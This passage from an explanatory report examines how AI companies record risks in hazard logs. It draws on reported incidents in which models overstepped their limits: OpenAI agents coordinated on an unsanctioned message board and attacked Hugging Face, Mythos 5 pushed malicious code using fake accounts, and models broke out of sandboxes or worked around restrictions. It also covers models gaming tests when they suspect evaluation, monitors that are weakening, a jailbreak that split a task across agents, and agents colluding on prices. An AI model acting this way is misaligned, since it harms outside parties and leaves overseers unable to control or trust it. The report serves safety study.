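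The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote this study, so a framework written with SaferAI's help had a good chance of matching them. That is a reason to discount G42's ranking, but it doesn't weaken the finding about unknown risks, on which G42 did almost as badly as everyone else.

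The frameworks have changed since then, and the findings on loss of control are the most out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that Google had no rule for accepting misalignment risk, but it has since added one. Meta has made loss of control one of its main areas. OpenAI has published tiers for loss of control and is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that SaferAI scored and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, which could lower its score in one area even if its scores rose elsewhere. Any new ranking would require scoring every framework again.

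### Severity as a rival explanation

A risk doesn't get into a frontier safety framework just because it is easy to measure. These frameworks exist to deal with severe harm, so they concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. Companies leave a chatbot's factual errors to other policies, even though they can count those errors much more easily than they can measure the chatbot's usefulness to a terrorist.

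Checking whether companies favour risks they can test for requires comparing risks that are equally severe. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen and a permanent loss of control over AI would both be catastrophes. In METR's December 2025 table, weapons appear repeatedly, while only three of the twelve companies name loss of control or misalignment. The gap looks smaller in SaferAI's categories, which treat automated AI research as a kind of loss-of-control risk. But a gap remains on either count, which suggests that companies do favour risks they can test for.

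The comparison is weaker than it looks because companies borrow from one another's frameworks, as OpenAI did from Meta's, so the twelve documents don't reflect independent decisions. Managers may also consider loss of control much less likely than many safety researchers do, and if so, they would leave it out even if they had a perfect test for it.

There is also evidence that companies will record a severe risk early. OpenAI says it published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models approached dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, cyberattack or AI research. It also tightened security for Astra because it could not rule out a critical capability. So a company can open an entry before it has evidence of the danger, and act on it without a firm result. In these cases, though, OpenAI had at least decided in advance what sort of result to look for.

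### The model nobody was monitoring

A company can also miss a risk that it has every means of measuring. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated the model. Constantin quotes him as saying, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected."

OpenAI already had a monitoring system, which it had concentrated on the internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, reasoning that these combined strong abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. Focusing on the work ranked as riskiest is a sensible way to save effort, but it gives a company little information about lower-ranked work. If the company has ranked something too low, it may not find out until something goes wrong.

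According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but OpenAI missed several chances to discover what was happening. A lack of imagination is therefore only part of the explanation, and the cost of monitoring may be another. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, so wider coverage was feasible. But wider coverage takes a lot of computing power, which gives any company a reason to believe that its unmonitored work is safe.

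Axios reported that, after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had discovered that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Nobody seems to have connected those events with a wider problem until OpenAI's accident gave them a reason to look.

This is evidence about monitoring rather than registers. OpenAI had already warned of this kind of escape in its framework. The error was in estimating how close one particular model was to being dangerous.

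### A pandemic on the wrong row

In its July 2024 report on preparedness, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza outbreak. The government's only pandemic strategy, written for influenza in 2011, paid too little attention to preventing the disease from spreading. The Inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios.

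The 2017 edition of the National Risk Register covered diseases nobody had seen before, in a row for emerging infectious diseases that was separate from pandemic influenza. It suggested that such a disease might kill up to 100 people, compared with as many as 750,000 for influenza. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

Officials had also considered coronaviruses. In 2016 they held an exercise based on an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that had recently spread through hospitals in South Korea. The problem was probably the quality of the evidence behind the numbers. Planners had plenty of evidence on influenza, which had caused four pandemics since 1918. SARS and MERS had caused very few cases in Britain, and anyone who extrapolated from them would have expected a small outbreak.

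Officials quantified the risk and got it badly wrong. A blank cell might have been better, because it would have given readers a reason to ask about the risk. The figure of 100 deaths needed a note saying that it was based on two recent diseases, either of which could have spread much further if the virus had been slightly different.

### Not measurable, not imagined or not wanted

A risk may be missing from a register because nobody can measure it, in which case more research would help, or because nobody has thought of it, in which case a more thorough search for risks would help. It may also be missing because somebody would prefer not to write it down, and then probably only a rule imposed from outside the organisation would help.

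Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing AI risk by whether experts lack a scientific consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to follow agreed practice. Estimating the probability of losing control of an AI system belongs in the first group. Failing to explain why a risk was excluded seems to belong in the third, because an explanation takes a few sentences and no new science.

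They also divide risk identification into finding the source of a risk and working out the associated events, controls and consequences. Organisations can succeed at the first task but fail at the second. British officials, for example, had identified new diseases as a source of risk but misjudged how severe one could be. Several AI companies have identified loss of control as a risk but have few controls to list for it.

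Ziosi and colleagues leave recording and reporting out of their paper's scope, so it doesn't test whether registers omit things. They also warn that an area with few listed problems may be poorly understood. The paper isn't independent of the SaferAI study, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote both.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can measure the risk | Frameworks cover testable risks more often than equally severe ones that are hard to test | Companies rarely give probabilities even for the risks they include |
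| Nobody has thought of it | Nine of twelve companies make no commitment to search for unknown risks | Several companies name loss of control, and researchers have written about it for years |
| Somebody would rather not record it | Some companies have withdrawn or weakened commitments without explaining why | Meta and Google have given loss of control or misalignment more weight since 2025 |

Companies that leave loss of control off their lists must know about the risk, because their competitors discuss it in public. Cohere, for example, explicitly considered autonomous models before leaving them out. A study of published lists couldn't detect the omission of a risk that nobody has described, because the researchers' criteria would leave it out too.

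Difficulty with measurement is a poor excuse for the missing searches, because a company can promise to look for new risks without measuring them. Stelling and colleagues note that researchers had described methods for open-ended red teaming by 2022, and that an early version of OpenAI's own framework had a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk. In that version, OpenAI also called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that SaferAI scored contains no such workstream, and the text alone doesn't show why. OpenAI may have decided that its periodic reviews served the same purpose, or it may have wanted fewer obligations.

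Google's revisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google can hardly claim that no number is possible after publishing one, but it may have concluded that this one was arbitrary. Stelling and colleagues complain that, without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding.

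Difficulty with measurement is hardest to tell apart from reluctance when a company says that its methods are immature. A company that can't measure a risk would say this, but so would one with legal or commercial reasons to avoid the subject. One small clue is that OpenAI published tiers for much the same abilities as its Research Categories after European rules required it to. The science had advanced by a year in the meantime, so this is far from proof, but it suggests that the difficulty of measuring these abilities did not completely prevent the company from writing something down.

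Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. An auditor who could read the dated versions of an internal register could check whether the company tended to add hard-to-measure risks soon after researchers developed a test, an accident happened, or a regulator asked.

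## How far alignment research can support an entry

A new test or an accident can justify opening an entry, but it won't fill every cell. Alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend, produce four main kinds of evidence. They can demonstrate that a behaviour is possible, measure how often it occurs in a given test, investigate an incident in real use, or use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to look for a cause. If a team puts evidence in the wrong cell, its entry will look better supported than it is.

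| Kind of evidence | Cell it can fill | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Hazard | How often the behaviour occurs |
| Measured rate | Likelihood, under the conditions of the test | Whether real use resembles the test |
| Incident | Hazard and consequence | The rate, unless someone also counts the uneventful runs |
| Interpretability | Cause, and sometimes controls | Whether the same cause operates elsewhere |

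None of the four helps much with severity when nobody has seen the worst outcome. They also mostly concern one model at a time, so a team logging a multi-agent risk would need tests of agents in groups.

### An example of each kind

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model took action against real people. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

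In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then reproduced the behaviour in simulated copies of the test and asked the model about the test's scope. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

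After this demonstration, a safety team could record "agent may attack people outside its task" as a hazard, and a manager could no longer fairly mark the entry "not considered credible". The team would still leave the likelihood cell blank, because the researchers had copied a situation in which the model had already misbehaved, and its behaviour there is a poor guide to how often it would misbehave in ordinary work.

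*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from "honeypots", which are tasks with a tempting shortcut that the model shouldn't take. In one of them, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, in 57 per cent. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero on almost every other task and averaged about 10 per cent across the whole set. Because the rate depends so much on the test, a log that gives one of these figures has to name the test as well. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

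It is hard to calculate a rate from incidents because the right denominator is unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet.

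Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or one in every 47,000. It found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which lowered the rate to one in every 120 million. Claude had not become any safer between the two searches. Most of the extra transcripts probably came from work in which it had no chance of reaching a real system.

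The figure was far higher in AISI's test, where the model did have that chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 10 runs with unsanctioned actions among 122 attempts by seven models, so the other six models apparently accounted for only one. An incident count can support a likelihood estimate only if someone also counts the occasions on which the incident could have happened.

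Incidents can still justify controls before anyone knows how often they occur. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A safety team could use the report to fill in the consequence cell (minor so far) and the controls cell. The team could also record that such behaviour occurs outside tests, because some of the actions took place during internal use.

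Evidence about causes comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, describes researchers strengthening particular patterns of that activity. When they strengthened patterns associated with caution or perfectionism, the model deliberated more and took fewer destructive actions. Strengthening patterns associated with positive emotions made it act without pausing to assess the risk. In runs without intervention, positive-emotion activity also tended to be higher before destructive actions.

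The researchers changed the model's internal state and its behaviour changed with it, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation alone. The safety team had three guesses in its cause cell (misalignment, malicious instructions and a badly worded task) and could add "acts without assessing the risk". One possible control for that cause is human approval before anything irreversible. But the labels on internal patterns can be misleading. When the researchers strongly amplified patterns associated with unsafe behaviour, the model behaved more safely, apparently because the patterns also represent the idea that the behaviour is wrong.

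### The "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In a hazard log, "low" would go in the risk level cell.

In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for previous models. On 1 September, in its system card for Fable 5.1, it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", where it remained for Mythos 5.2.

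Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, and counts how often they go beyond it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.2.

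A handful of incidents raised the rating, and a twelvefold fall in a measured rate did not lower it again. That seems reasonable, because the sandbox test covers a behaviour Anthropic already knew to look for, whereas much of the catastrophic risk would come from misalignment nobody has noticed. The newer model is also more capable, so any misalignment it has could do more damage.

The 3.1 per cent figure would be more useful in a narrower entry, such as the one about the coding agent's passwords. It is still a rate per opportunity, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose. If one real task in 10,000 offered the agent a similar opening, the agent would take it about three times in every million tasks at 3.1 per cent, and 39 times at 39 per cent. Anthropic's test didn't measure how often such openings occur in real work, so the team would have to find that out from its own servers.

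The broader rating rests on a long argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The argument is built from eight claims, one of which is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four grounds for this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes it deliberately designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It states the conclusion from each ground more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

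Several weak grounds can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts from even odds that a model has such a misalignment, and that each of the four grounds divides the odds by three. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. If two of the grounds repeat the other two, perhaps because the experience with earlier models came from similar tests, the odds fall only to 1 to 9, or 10 per cent. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the grounds at once.

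No formula converts all this into a rating of "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's risk assessments "a function of vibes", although he adds that they usually lead to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. His description of the method is fair, and could also apply to many ratings in conventional hazard logs, but it doesn't show that the rating is wrong. A reader of the log would still want to know what finding would have raised the rating from "low" to the next level.

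### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, includes results from the institute's pre-release tests of models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one of these tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

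Other published figures are lower, but they measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, discusses a stricter measure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects that awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

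*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Suspicion matters most when tests find no failures. If the safety team runs its coding agent through 500 independent tests and sees no failures, the highest failure rate it can't exclude at 95 per cent confidence is about three divided by the number of tests, or 0.6 per cent. By the same rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

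But the team may not want to count every test. The table applies the two percentages for Mythos 5.2 to the same 500 tests.

| Tests that count | Number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 500 | 0.6% |
| All except the 43% in which awareness seems to have shaped a choice | 285 | About 1% |
| Only the 4% in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test | 20 | About 15% |

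The last row is the pessimistic reading. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, in which case all 500 tests count. The 96 per cent figure also includes cases where the model only raised the possibility of a test. Even so, the gap between 0.6 and 15 per cent is too wide for a log to give a single bound without explaining which tests it is based on.

The bound also assumes that the 500 tests are independent. If the team ran 25 scenarios 20 times each, and the agent always responds to a given scenario in the same way, the team has only 25 independent results. The bound is then 3 ÷ 25, or 12 per cent, even if the agent does not suspect that it is being tested.

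### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The bound depends on whether a model that suspects it is being tested behaves differently, and the evidence is mixed. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs in the honeypot. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 as well.

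OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose changed the results substantially. They did better when given the correct purpose and worse when given an incorrect one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps.

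The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The line in the honeypot experiment revealed both that there was a test and that it was about behaviour, which is close to stating its purpose. On this reading, a model that works out what its testers want to see may behave better than usual, and one that guesses wrongly may behave worse. A high rate of suspicion would then be less worrying in itself than a high rate of correct guesses about the test's purpose.

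A rough calculation shows how much this might matter for the sandbox result. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, and suspicion reduced its misuse by the same factor as in the honeypot, from 34 to 7. If u is its misuse rate when it suspects nothing, then 0.04u + 0.96 × (7 ÷ 34)u = 3.1 per cent, which gives a u of about 13 per cent. That is four times the reported rate but a third of Mythos 5's. In the most extreme case, with all the misuse in the 4 per cent of scenarios where the model suspected nothing, u would be 78 per cent, twice Mythos 5's rate.

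These figures are only an illustration, because they combine three unrelated tests and Mythos 5's 39 per cent might need a correction too. They suggest that the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than it looks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, which have examined the models more closely, also disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better.

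cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card measures how common evaluation awareness is but gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by publishing the sandbox result separately for scenarios with and without signs of suspicion. This would not settle the matter, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also differ in how tempting they are. Anthropic would get better evidence by adding or removing information about the test in otherwise identical scenarios.

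### The dispute over contrived tests

Some critics think that alignment tests exaggerate the danger because researchers weaken the sandbox, switch off safeguards against misuse, and build a scenario in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to succeed. They argue that a model that concludes the scenario is fictional and plays along has done nothing worse than a person who robs a bank in a video game. Anthropic's four incidents give this argument some support, because Claude's instructions described a simulation and hacking was its task. So does the OpenAI result, since models that behave worse in tests than in real use will look more dangerous than they are.

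Other critics worry about the opposite problem, that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave well only until it ends. Both criticisms can be right about the same test, because one model might treat an obviously fictional scenario as a game and another might treat it as an evaluation.

Defenders reply that nobody can study rare failures by waiting for them. Aircraft engineers bend a wing until it breaks, even though no pilot will load it that heavily, because they need to know where and how it fails. Artificial conditions also let researchers change one thing at a time, as they did with the extra line in the honeypot experiment.

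The AISI incident gives defenders a better answer to the video game comparison. Mythos 5 thought, for bad reasons, that its real targets were simulated. If a model tends to decide that people aren't real when they are in the way of its task, that tendency is part of the hazard. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thinks it is in a simulation. Their case is stronger because Mythos 5 also attacked in situations where it had answered that people would be hurt.

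Defenders and critics of this research are partly arguing about different cells of the hazard log. Defenders are right about the hazard cell, where one well-documented failure in an artificial test is enough to justify an entry. Critics are mostly right about the likelihood cell, because a failure rate from an artificial test may be too high or too low, and nobody yet knows which. A test that finds no failure is weakest as evidence in the closure cell, where it would be used to close an entry. The "cannot rule out" wording of Google's stealth level therefore suits this evidence better than a requirement to prove danger.

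One option is to rely less on tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that efforts to control models should centre on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between tests and real use, which would let it correct its test results over time. Real use has the advantage of not being contrived, although a model could still suspect that it is a test.

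This helps only if monitoring works, and monitoring may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, conclude that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If monitors miss half of all failures, a count of incidents in real use will be half the true number, and the company won't know to double the count unless it has tested the monitors separately.

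The safety team can still write something useful in its likelihood cell: "The agent did not fail in any of 500 tests, but in 480 of them it considered that it might be in a test. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 per cent if suspicion makes no difference, and about 15 per cent if only the other 20 tests count." The team should also add a new model version as a trigger, because what it learns about suspicion in one version may not hold for the next. A single line about the test barely affected Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's rate to a fifth.

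## Who records risks that arise between AI agents

A safety team that runs 500 tests on its coding agent learns how the agent behaves when it works alone, but very little about how it will behave alongside a thousand copies of itself or with an agent that another company runs. A hazard log with one section per model has the same gap. Each row covers something that one model can do or tends to do, so a harm that requires two agents has no obvious row, and neither model's owner has an obvious duty to add one.

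### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides failures in groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when two shops' pricing agents learn to follow each other's price increases.

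The same tendency can be a strength in one setting and a hazard in another. A developer can record that its model readily cooperates with other agents, but nobody can rate the severity of that tendency without knowing whether the model will work in a software team or a market.

The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Risk factor | Example |
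|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows that a server is about to close, and the agents relying on it do not |
| Network effects | A wrong figure passes from one agent's report into dozens of others |
| Selection pressures | Shops keep the pricing agents that earn most, including those that follow a rival's increases |
| Destabilising dynamics | Two trading agents react to each other's sales until the price collapses |
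| Commitment and trust | Two agents would both gain from a deal, but neither can rely on the other to keep it |
| Emergent agency | A group pursues a goal that nobody gave to any member |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker splits a forbidden job into harmless-looking parts for different agents |

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the same foundation, Anderson recalls a hacking group that split up an espionage job for Claude in this way and got past its safeguards. Hammond and colleagues warn that their factors overlap and may not be complete, so the list works better as prompts for finding hazards than as headings for a log.

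### What groups do that single agents do not

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment on each kind of failure. In the miscoordination experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of episodes, although groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85 per cent.

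To study conflict, the researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any copy about the others. Copies of every model tested soon treated the others as deliberate obstructors and began to sabotage them. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

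In the collusion experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A team that wrote "agents cannot message each other" in the controls column would have overestimated how well that control worked.

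Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten of the tasks asked for a business plan and drew on real cases in which American regulators had penalised a company. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams wrote more effective plans but scored 2.92 points lower on a 1-to-7 ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals.

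The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split up the work, so an agent that only had to project revenue didn't consider who might be hurt. And when an agent did object, the others tended to ignore it and then leave it off their emails. A developer keeping a log for the single model might reasonably list refusal as a control, because the model does refuse when it works alone, but the team worked around the refusal.

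With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the business plans and one of the two software tasks, but stayed the same on the other software task. The OpenAI models tested showed no overall gap. A safety team therefore can't assume that working in groups makes every model do worse by the same amount, and has to test each new model in the arrangement it plans to use.

Group size can also matter. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which pairs of agents choose one of two words and score points if they match. For one pair of words, single copies of GPT-4o had no preference. Small groups settled on the same word in 63 per cent of runs, and the largest groups did so every time. With a Llama model and another pair of words, single agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more shifted towards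 the other. A company that tested its agents only in pairs could miss these effects.

These models are now old, and Flint and colleagues mostly simulated agents from measured response probabilities. Critics of an earlier study of the game, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), suspected that the models had already seen such games in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups favoured one word even when their members started out neutral. The dispute matters less for a hazard log, because a single-agent test will miss a bias that appears only in groups, even if the bias comes from training data.

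*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects more broadly that no study of this kind shows its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. That limits what anyone can conclude about aligned agents. But no developer can show that its model is perfectly aligned either. A developer would base its log on tests of the model alone, and those tests would have missed the difference between the agents in these studies and perfectly aligned ones.

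### The OpenAI agents' message board

When Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages for others in a service they all used. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group learn about the scoring.

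About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. They recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. They also believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

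METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board in the hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. That share may overstate the effect of the group, because these agents were not typical. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of the total. Anderson suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, which may have made them easier to persuade. Nobody has reported what the same agents would have done without the board, but METR thinks the group reached several milestones that an agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

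The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied to the investigators, but could not rule it out.

### Which log would have held it

OpenAI hasn't published its internal logs, so the table shows only where an entry would most naturally have gone.

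| Log | A likely row | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | Cheats on tests when it gets stuck | Other agents may help it |
| The hacking test's | Some tasks may be impossible, and safeguards against misuse are off | Agents on different tasks can pool their work |
| The shared service's | Users can see traces of one another's activity | The users are agents with a reason to communicate |
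| Hugging Face's | An intruder is using stolen credentials | The intruder is a group of agents from another company's test |

Even if every row in a hazard log were accurate and had a competent owner, the log could still omit a hazard that arises between agents. OpenAI needed a row that said something like "agents that should work separately can leave messages for one another". It could have been a placeholder entry with the question "Can two agents in separate sandboxes exchange a note?" Staff could have tested this in an afternoon without estimating any probability.

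Some staff saw the hazard. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on 27 June led responders to a message board that agents had built during an earlier run of the test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity took down the shared service. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, so they fixed the weakness and set up a fresh copy, which also erased the messages. The incident response leaders did not know about the board or grasp its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

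OpenAI had properly closed a narrow hazard, but the broader one stayed open. Its report concludes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The company is now writing triggers that include unauthorised coordination between agents, and is specifying which teams must respond.

### A small chance multiplied by 1,200

Suppose that each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a harmful course that the others would follow. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. Yet a team that tested a single agent 500 times would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the team's log gives a likelihood per agent, a reader also needs to know how many agents will run at once.

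The assumption that the others would follow a single agent may be too pessimistic. If three agents were needed to persuade the rest, the chance would fall to about 12 per cent. In the word game, a small committed minority could overturn a convention the group had already settled on, but the size of the minority needed to lead a group into a harmful course of action is unknown and probably varies with the task.

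Assuming that agents act independently is worse, because agents that can see one another copy what they see. Each agent that joins therefore makes the next more likely to join. In the hours after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's files, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

Copies of one model also behave similarly before they communicate. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a single model.

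Shared training changes the calculation in a way that can mislead readers of the log. Suppose one model version in ten has a flaw that gives every copy a 1 per cent chance of starting the harmful course, and the other nine don't have it. The average chance per agent is still 0.1 per cent, and the expected number of agents that start is still 1.2. But the chance that at least one starts is now about 10 per cent instead of 70. If the company has the flawed version, about 12 agents will start, and about as many will start almost every time it launches another 1,200. The harm is therefore less likely but larger, and removing one bad agent is far less likely to stop it.

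A shared situation has a similar effect. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The likelihood therefore depended heavily on who had chosen the tasks, which the model's developers would not normally record.

Anderson concludes that the monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, because a copy may share the flaw it is supposed to catch.

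### How railways and airlines handle shared hazards

Railway engineers often have to log hazards that belong to two companies. They call these interface hazards because they arise where two systems meet. For example, the electrical equipment on a new train can interfere with the track circuits that show signallers where trains are. The train and the signalling may each pass their own tests, but when they are used together, the signaller could be unable to detect a train.

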